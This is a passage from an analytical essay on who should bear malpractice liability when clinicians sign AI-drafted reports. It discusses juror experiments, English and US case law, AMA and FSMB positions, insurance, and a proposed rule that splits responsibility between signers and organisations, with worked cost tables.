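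A doctor who rejects an AI's standard advice departs from both the AI and normal care, so comparing doctors who gave the same dose helps isolate the effect of the AI's advice. US adults rated the unusual dose 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if it hadn't. For the standard dose, the ratings were 5.45 and 5.03. The AI's support raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it raised the rating for the unusual dose by nearly twice as much but had no clear effect for the standard one.

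These differences are modest, and every average was above the middle of the scale, so participants tended to find even the least popular decision reasonable. The researchers also excluded about 43% of participants for not finishing or failing attention checks.

### How far vignettes predict real trials

Real jurors hear much more evidence than a vignette contains, and they usually see the scan. The 2016 article *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who says this can hurt the defence because jurors can see an abnormality for themselves once someone has pointed it out, and then find it hard to excuse an expert who missed it. Defence experts might counter this by explaining how faint the bleed looked before anyone knew it was there.

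The percentages aren't the patient's chances of winning, either. Jurors deliberate, and many courts require a unanimous or nearly unanimous verdict, so it's hard to predict the outcome from a 53 to 47 split. Participants in the treatment experiment were also told to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing for a real patient to prove.

None of the vignettes described a radiologist who signed an AI-written report, let alone one who signed it unread. Jurors might be far less forgiving of signing a report unread than of an honest misreading, but the experiments didn't test this. The findings may still influence real cases. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* study, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such findings can help hospitals decide whether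 to settle.

### The bind for a signer who disagrees

Suppose a radiologist overrules 100 of the AI's alarms and is right about 95 of them. Those 95 patients avoid needless tests and have no reason to sue, so no court hears about them. The other five may sue, and each jury will learn that the AI had found the problem.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Their safest response to an alarm they doubt is to order another test, which causes patients anxiety and discomfort and adds a cost that everyone shares. But when the AI finds nothing, a radiologist who wrongly agrees seems to face no more blame than one who had no AI, so fear of a lawsuit gives signers no extra reason to look for what the AI missed. Breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking experiment were worst at catching these missed findings.

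Writing down the reason for disagreeing with the AI could help, though none of the experiments tested it. In the longer attestation for a chest CT, the radiologist states that they deleted the AI's mention of fluid because they didn't see any on the images. If the fluid was there, that sentence proves the radiologist considered the AI's finding and rejected it. A jury could see this as evidence of care or as an admission.

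### Must a doctor defer to a better machine?

If an AI system diagnoses more accurately than most doctors, a court could decide that overruling it is negligent. Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use demonstrably superior machines for some diagnoses. Simon thinks this depends on how widely doctors use the technology, and expects the standard to change one specialty at a time.

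Berz argues that English law imposes no general duty to defer. Under a 1957 case, *Bolam*, doctors aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho*, decided in 1997, added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A duty to follow AI could arise, in Berz's view, only if four conditions hold:

- Regulators have approved the system.
- A body such as NICE, which issues guidance for the National Health Service, has endorsed it.
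- It suits the particular patient.
- The doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave its answer.

A doctor who departed from such a system would then need a good reason, such as evidence that the system works badly for patients like this one, and not just general unease about AI.

One argument for this position is that good average performance says little about a single result. Berz gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, the chance that a flagged woman has it is

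(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 9%.

About ten of every eleven flags are false, so a doctor who questions one isn't being unreasonable. A system can also be better on average but worse for patients who have rare conditions or come from groups that were scarce in its training data.

Berz also argues that an AI that beats the average doctor may not beat the particular doctor who overruled it. This argument is less convincing, because negligence law judges doctors against an ordinary competent colleague, not against their own record. A radiologist with excellent results could cite them to defend overruling the AI, but one with poor results would struggle to argue that the AI's advantage was irrelevant.

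The condition that doctors understand the AI's answer is also debatable. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Berz replies that approval of an AI system doesn't yet give doctors that kind of assurance. But large trials like MASAI could provide it without explaining any individual score. Berz also acknowledges that explanations sometimes overwhelm doctors.

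Doctors can also be negligent for following AI. Berz argues that using an endorsed system within its intended limits is good evidence of reasonable care, but that relying on it blindly when the patient's symptoms or other tests contradict it may not be. A signer therefore can't avoid liability by always agreeing with the AI. Berz's article covers diagnostic systems and excludes generative AI, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to AI-drafted reports. A draft may contain dozens of separate claims, and it is hard to say what deferring to all of them would mean.

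### When the records are missing

Hospitals may worry about logs becoming evidence, but missing logs might also affect how a judge views a case. Berz discusses two English cases. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out noise assessments that the law required, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's more sceptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to hold a missing call log against the defendant, because there had been no duty to keep it.

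A hospital's position may therefore depend on whether it had a duty to keep the AI's drafts and logs. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, once those obligations apply. Six months is short, since a patient may not discover a missed cancer until years after the radiologist signed the report.

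## Dividing liability among signer, organisation and developer

A good liability rule would compensate injured people, give signers a reason to keep reading what they sign, make the organisation fund enough review time, and push the developer to reduce errors. Most proposals do only one or two of these things. Compensation also requires someone who can still pay when the harm is discovered. A patient may learn of a missed cancer years after the report, when the radiologist may have retired and the developer may have closed.

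### The signer answers for everything

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the US boards that license and discipline doctors, emphasises human accountability in its guidance on AI (FSMB, 2024). According to TechTarget, the federation wants clinicians to answer for any harm that results from their use of AI, and states that physicians who choose to use it "accept responsibility for responding appropriately to the AI's recommendations". The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025) likewise keeps doctors legally and professionally responsible for any care decision that AI influences. Doctors may not have chosen the AI they use, but Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability* notes that under the federation's guidance, they remain responsible even when the hospital supplies it.

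This position partly reflects the boards' powers, since they can discipline clinicians who use AI but can't regulate AI directly. The guidance may also require less than its critics think. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Law360 that it would make physicians "solely liable" for harm. But a duty to respond appropriately to a recommendation is a duty to take care, not a guarantee that the result will be right.

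Physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make the best case for keeping responsibility with the doctor. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports their view that AI may identify a patient's illness, but that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks this patient should accept. Good doctors often depart from the textbook treatment, and someone has to be accountable for that decision. A clinician who will be accountable for the outcome, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from software that faces no consequences.

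Parsons and Rodman add that this ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A radiologist with 20 seconds per draft has a stake but no time to reason. Parsons and Rodman are also writing about treatment decisions, whereas whether a draft has overlooked a brain bleed is mostly a question of fact. A greater stake doesn't help a signer who can't look at the scan properly.

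Making the signer solely liable gives signers a reason to read what they sign, but gives the organisation no reason to pay for the time this takes. The developer has little reason to improve its product. In medicine, the patient can recover only what the doctor or the doctor's insurer can pay. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (July 2026) complained that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability.

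### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the people nearest a machine end up blamed for failures they had little control over. The blame they absorb protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light led operators to think that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators.

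A radiologist who must approve 500 drafts a day is in a similar position. The developer built the model and the hospital set the workload, but the radiologist's name is on the report. Toro-Tobon and colleagues complain that the "clinician in the loop" approach is shifting responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

Elish describes people who get more blame than their control warrants. That doesn't excuse signers who do have control, such as Radiologist A, who averaged 43 reports a day and could have spent more than 16 seconds on an abdominal CT.

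The injured can also be paid while the wrong person is blamed. Uber settled with the pedestrian's family within weeks of the 2018 self-driving crash, and prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not the company. Under Elish's critique, a signer can still be personally responsible, but a liability rule has to consider what the signer could have done differently.

### The organisation answers because it sets the workload

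Ehrenfeld told Law360 that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. He told TechNation that this will often be the developer, the vendor, or whoever bought or installed the software, rather than the person using it. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 he was surprised by how much emphasis the federation had placed on physicians. He suggested that hospital systems should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly.

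The invented radiology group shows why it matters who pays. Suppose a missed error does $500 of harm on average, with most doing none and a few doing a great deal. At an error rate of 2%, signers who read all 1,000 drafts each day catch 14 of the 20 errors and prevent $7,000 of harm. The review costs $5,000 a day, so it is worth doing overall. The table shows whether it is also worth doing for the people who decide whether to review.

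| Who pays for review, and how much of the harm they bear | Cost of review | Harm they avoid bearing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers, 10% | $5,000 | $700 | They sign unread |
| Signers, 100% | $5,000 | $7,000 | They read, if they accept the job |
| Organisation, 50% | $5,000 | $3,500 | It doesn't fund review |
| Organisation, 100% | $5,000 | $7,000 | It funds review |

If signers were liable for all the harm, they would owe $3,000 a day for the six errors they missed. Each of the six signers would owe $500 out of daily earnings of $900. An organisation can spread the same cost over 1,000 reports, at $3 per report.

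The group gains from funding review only if it expects to bear at least 71% of the harm ($5,000 / $7,000). Real hospitals probably bear far less, because most injured patients never sue. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) estimated that negligent injuries in New York hospitals led to claims less than 2% of the time. If the group bore 2% of the harm, it would spend $5,000 a day to avoid $140. Legal costs and bad publicity would raise the $140, but probably not 35-fold. Making the organisation liable on paper therefore may not be enough to get review funded.

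The threat of lawsuits can also direct review towards the wrong patients. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists factors that affect an injured person's chance of compensation, including how easily they can prove negligence and how attractive their case is to lawyers. A hospital that tried only to minimise lawsuits would check AI work most carefully for patients who were likely to sue, rather than those an error was likely to harm most.

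Liability rules also differ in whether the organisation pays for every harmful error or only when it was negligent. If courts enforced a negligence rule perfectly, the group would still fund review, because it would otherwise be liable for at least the $7,000 of harm that review prevents. But once it had reviewed properly, it would owe nothing for the six errors its signers missed, and the patients harmed by those errors would get no compensation. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would cover those patients too.

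### When full review stops being worth the money

If each missed error causes $500 of harm, full review is worth its cost only while the AI's error rate is above about 1.4%. The next table shows whether reviewing everything or reviewing nothing is cheaper for a group that pays for both the review and all the remaining harm.

| AI's error rate | Harm that full review would prevent | Cheapest choice | Harm that remains | Group's total cost |
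|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $7,000 | Full review | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| 1% | $3,500 | No review | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.2% | $700 | No review | $1,000 | $1,000 |

When the error rate halves from 2% to 1%, the group stops reviewing, so patients suffer more harm. The same happened in the earlier example about signers' incentives, but here the group compensates the patients and still saves $3,000 a day, which is an economic improvement. A patient whose cancer went unnoticed might disagree, so a hospital could reasonably keep reviewing scans where a mistake could be fatal.

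The result also depends heavily on the figure of $500 per missed error. At the $10,000 used in the earlier example, full review would be worth its cost even at an error rate of 0.2%. The group should therefore estimate the harm separately for each type of scan, because an average could justify dropping review where it is most valuable.

Sampling can be worthwhile even when full review isn't. Reading a random 50 reports a day costs $250. At an error rate of 0.2%, it directly prevents only about $35 of harm, for a net cost of $215 a day, or roughly $54,000 over a year of 250 working days. But if an update pushed the error rate back up to 2%, signers would find about seven errors in the sample over two working weeks, instead of fewer than one. Each day of unread reports at the higher rate does an extra $9,000 of harm, so sampling pays for itself if it helps the group discover such faults a total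 of six days sooner each year.

A group that stops reading most reports should also stop having radiologists sign the unread ones as reviewed. Where the law requires a signature on every report, lawmakers would have to change it first. Until they do, the group has to keep paying for full review or ask its staff to sign something false.

### The developer answers for faults in its product

Only the developer can retrain the model, and one repair can protect patients in every hospital that uses it. The AMA argued similarly in an earlier policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnoses their systems directly cause, and must accept that liability (*AMA Advances New Principles to Put AI into Practice*, Nashville Medical News).

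This is harder to apply to drafts that a person signs. If the developer paid for every missed error, the radiology group would be spending $5,000 a day on review to save the developer $7,000. The developer could offer a discount in return for proper review, but it would have to monitor the group's signers to know whether they were reviewing properly. Full developer liability is therefore a good way to reduce errors in the drafts but a poor way to get the review funded.

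Holding the organisation liable already gives the developer some reason to improve its system. According to the table, the group would pay up to $3,000 a day more for a system with an error rate of 1% than for one with 2%, and up to $7,000 more for one with 0.2%. This incentive works only if the buyer knows the error rates. A developer with a poor system has good reason not to publish its rate, so the law would have to require disclosure or let the buyer recover its losses when the AI performs worse than promised.

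### The American Medical Association's proposals

*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) dates the AMA's framework on liability for clinical AI to 29 October 2026. The AMA's announcement (AMA, 2026) calls for clear accountability to protect patients and support responsible innovation. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA believes doctors shouldn't have to shield patients from an AI system's mistakes when they have little say in how others build and deploy it. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contractual promises to cover another party's losses.

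Two weeks later the AMA adopted a more specific policy. Bettelheim reports that it asks for federal and state laws to do the following:

- Protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- Require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance.
- Make those companies disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

Under the policy, hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would also be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular AI product. The AMA's earlier policy already assigned "all applicable liability" to whoever mandates the use of AI. In *White House AI Action Plan*, its response to the federal AI plan, the association also supported limits on physicians' liability for AI errors.

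The AMA's best example is an AI that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may be unable to check what information the AI used. Making that physician pay wouldn't prevent the next mistake, but the hospital could fix the data feed.

The protection depends on what "as intended" means. If a product's instructions require a physician to review each draft, a physician who signs a draft without reading it hasn't used the product as intended and gets no protection, so signers still have a reason to read. But developers write the instructions, and one could require physicians to check every sentence against the full patient record, knowing that nobody has time to. The protection would then be worthless. The legal test would need to be whether the signer did the review that the instructions could reasonably require in the time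 available.

A law that covered only written mandates would have a similar problem. Suppose the radiology group tells its staff that using AI is optional, but sets a daily target of 167 reports in six hours. A radiologist who can't write that many from scratch in that time has no real choice. The law should therefore also count a workload as a mandate if people can meet it only by using the AI.

According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, because opaque systems make flaws hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices, and opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both positions concern monitoring rather than who should compensate patients, so they don't really answer the AMA.

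Hospitals raise a fair concern about opaque models, but they can monitor some things better than a developer can. A hospital knows how long its signers spend on each draft and which patients return with a missed diagnosis, while the developer may know neither. AdvaMed's objection to burdens unrelated to risk is reasonable for software that drafts appointment reminders, but less convincing for software that drafts CT reports.

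### Insurance for whoever operates the AI

Insurance mainly helps injured patients get paid, because it can cover them even if the responsible company has no money. It matters most when an AI acts without a signer. Doctronic had bought a malpractice policy covering its AI system, according to news coverage of the launch of its prescription-renewal pilot in Utah. It isn't clear whether Utah required this for the pilot, or whether the other companies in the state's pilots have similar cover. For anyone copying the idea, the policy's limit and exclusions are worth checking, because a policy that excludes errors made after a software update, for instance, would be of little use.

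Medical boards face a related gap because they can't discipline a doctor who wasn't involved. FSMB (2026) has set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards, particularly for AI tools that work with limited or no direct physician supervision.

Where the law doesn't require insurance, a buyer can negotiate for it. NSO, a provider of malpractice insurance for nurses, describes the current market as favourable to buyers. It advises them to bargain for a contract in which the developer indemnifies them, carries adequate insurance, provides information that helps them monitor the system, and waives the disclaimers in its terms of use. A large hospital system can probably get these terms, but a clinic with two doctors may have to accept the developer's standard ones, which is an argument for making insurance compulsory.

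Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the mistakes. Insurers can restore some of that incentive by charging less to organisations whose signers catch more planted errors. But they may not want to sell this insurance, because a faulty model can make the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals on the same day, while a surgeon's mistake usually injures one patient. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Compulsory insurance won't work if nobody sells it, so governments might have to cover the largest losses.

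### Does a human signature make matters worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) raises a more basic objection. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and harder to hold its vendor or the agency accountable. By this reasoning, a sign-off rule can do harm even if every signer is honest, because the hospital might never have bought the system without the rule.

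Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then get to review the case before the agency could go ahead.

The evidence on human review is more mixed than Green's first criticism suggests. In Biro's study, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies, but human review removed most of the serious errors from notes made by speech recognition. Whether people can oversee a system seems to depend on the type of error and how the review works. Public approval also suits a government agency better than a private radiology group. Getting it for every software update would take too long, and imperfect review still catches some errors in the meantime.

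The requirement for evidence would transfer well, though. Before the radiology group relied on signatures, it would have to show that its signers catch an acceptable share of planted errors at the pace it expects of them. If they couldn't, it would have to change the workload or do without the system. Testing the working conditions before anyone blamed the signer would also help with Elish's concern.

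### A combined rule

A better rule would hold the signer responsible for an honest review and the organisation responsible for the patient's loss. The table shows how this rule would apply to a harmful error in a signed report.

| What the evidence shows | The organisation | The signer |
|---|---|---|
| The signer had enough time, reviewed the draft and missed the error | Pays the patient | Protected |
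| The signer had enough time and signed unread | Pays the patient | Pays a penalty for false attestation |
| The workload made a proper review impossible, and the signer recorded what they hadn't checked | Pays the patient and a penalty | Protected |
| The workload made a proper review impossible, and the signer falsely claimed a full review | Pays the patient and a penalty | Pays a reduced penalty |

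The patient doesn't have to work out who was at fault, because the organisation pays in every row of the table. If the AI made more errors than its developer had disclosed, the organisation could recover part of the payment from the developer. Both would need enough insurance to cover their share.

The penalty for a false attestation should apply even if no patient is harmed, because signers control whether they read but not whether they notice a faint bleed. The penalty can be small. Suppose an audit has a 2% chance of exposing any given unread signature. If signing unread saves the signer $5 of time, a penalty above $250 removes the advantage. If the group pays for the time and the signer only avoids tedium they value at 50 cents, the threshold is $25. Medical boards could enforce the rule with their existing powers and reserve suspension for repeat offenders.

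An auditor can't prove from an activity log that someone read a draft, and so should rely on more than one kind of evidence before imposing a penalty. The case is easy to decide when a signer never opened the scan or approved it in a few seconds. A signer who opened every scan but caught almost no planted errors may be inattentive, badly trained or tired, and needs help or different work rather than a fine for lying.

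The organisation's penalty must also apply without a lawsuit, because so few injured patients sue. A regulator could multiply the number of reports signed by the minutes a proper review takes, and compare the total with the hours the organisation paid for. The radiology group would have too few hours to review all 1,000 reports on a day when one of its six signers calls in sick. It can avoid a penalty by holding the 100 reports that the other five have no time to review, or by releasing the urgent ones clearly marked as unreviewed. If the five rush to approve all 1,000, the group saves about $500 and breaks the rule. The fine should exceed that saving by enough to make up for the days when nobody checks.

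The required review time should be based on tests of how long signers need to catch an agreed share of errors, because an organisation free to choose the figure would set it too low. The regulator should also check how many reports people actually sign, since a fee per report can create an impossible workload even without a quota.

### What could go wrong with it

Defensive paperwork is the most likely problem. If a documented review protects signers, they may spend their time on documentation instead of the scan. The longer attestation from the earlier example costs the group about $1,460 a day. At $500 per missed error, it pays for itself only if signers catch about three of the six errors they now miss each day. Asking for the measurement on a random fifth of reports costs about $790 a day, so signers would have to catch between one and two more errors. The attestation is worth more if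 signers would otherwise stop reading, but it should still be short. The law could specify what a signer has to record and give no extra protection for recording more.

The protection might also make signers careless, since they would no longer pay for errors they miss. They would still face the penalty for signing work they hadn't read, and they could still lose their job or licence. English hospitals have worked in a partly similar way for decades. NHS organisations pay negligence claims against the staff they employ, while the medical regulator can discipline the doctors. This suggests the arrangement is workable, but not how closely those doctors would read AI drafts.

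The protection should belong only to the signer, because organisations might otherwise try to use it themselves. A hospital could argue that its radiologist had documented a full review, so nobody was to blame and the patient should get no compensation.

Contracts are a more serious threat because they can undo the arrangement. A developer can require the hospital to cover its losses, and the hospital can require its contract radiologists to cover the hospital's. The signer would then bear the loss, as in Elish's crumple zone, whatever the law said about organisational liability. HeartWise's licence, which left final decisions to the clinic's doctors, shows that even a clause without an indemnity can help a developer in court. The law should make any clause that passes these losses to an individual signer unenforceable. As long as the patient can still claim from the hospital, the law could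 allow a developer and a large hospital more freedom, since both can negotiate a price for the risk.

An organisation could also employ its signers through a small company with no assets and claim that this company set the workload. The rule should therefore apply to whoever deployed the AI and decided how many drafts needed signing, regardless of who employs the signers.

The hardest objection to answer is that the combined rule treats AI drafts more harshly than human ones. Suppose radiologists who write reports without AI leave an important error in 1% of them. At $500 per error, that is $5,000 of harm a day, but the group pays for little of it because careful radiologists who miss something usually aren't negligent. With AI drafts and full review, only 0.6% of reports contain an error, but under the combined rule the group would pay for all $3,000 of harm. The group could therefore save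 money by going back to writing reports without AI, even though that causes more harm.

Lawmakers could avoid this by making the organisation pay for harmful errors in all signed reports, whether a person or an AI drafted them. That would be a much larger change to malpractice law, and hospitals would presumably fight it. A cheaper compromise would be to make organisations pay in full only for AI-drafted errors above the rate that radiologists reach without AI. With an error rate of 0.6%, the group would owe nothing under the new rule, so it would have no reason to give up the safer system. However, the patients harmed by those six errors would still have to prove negligence.
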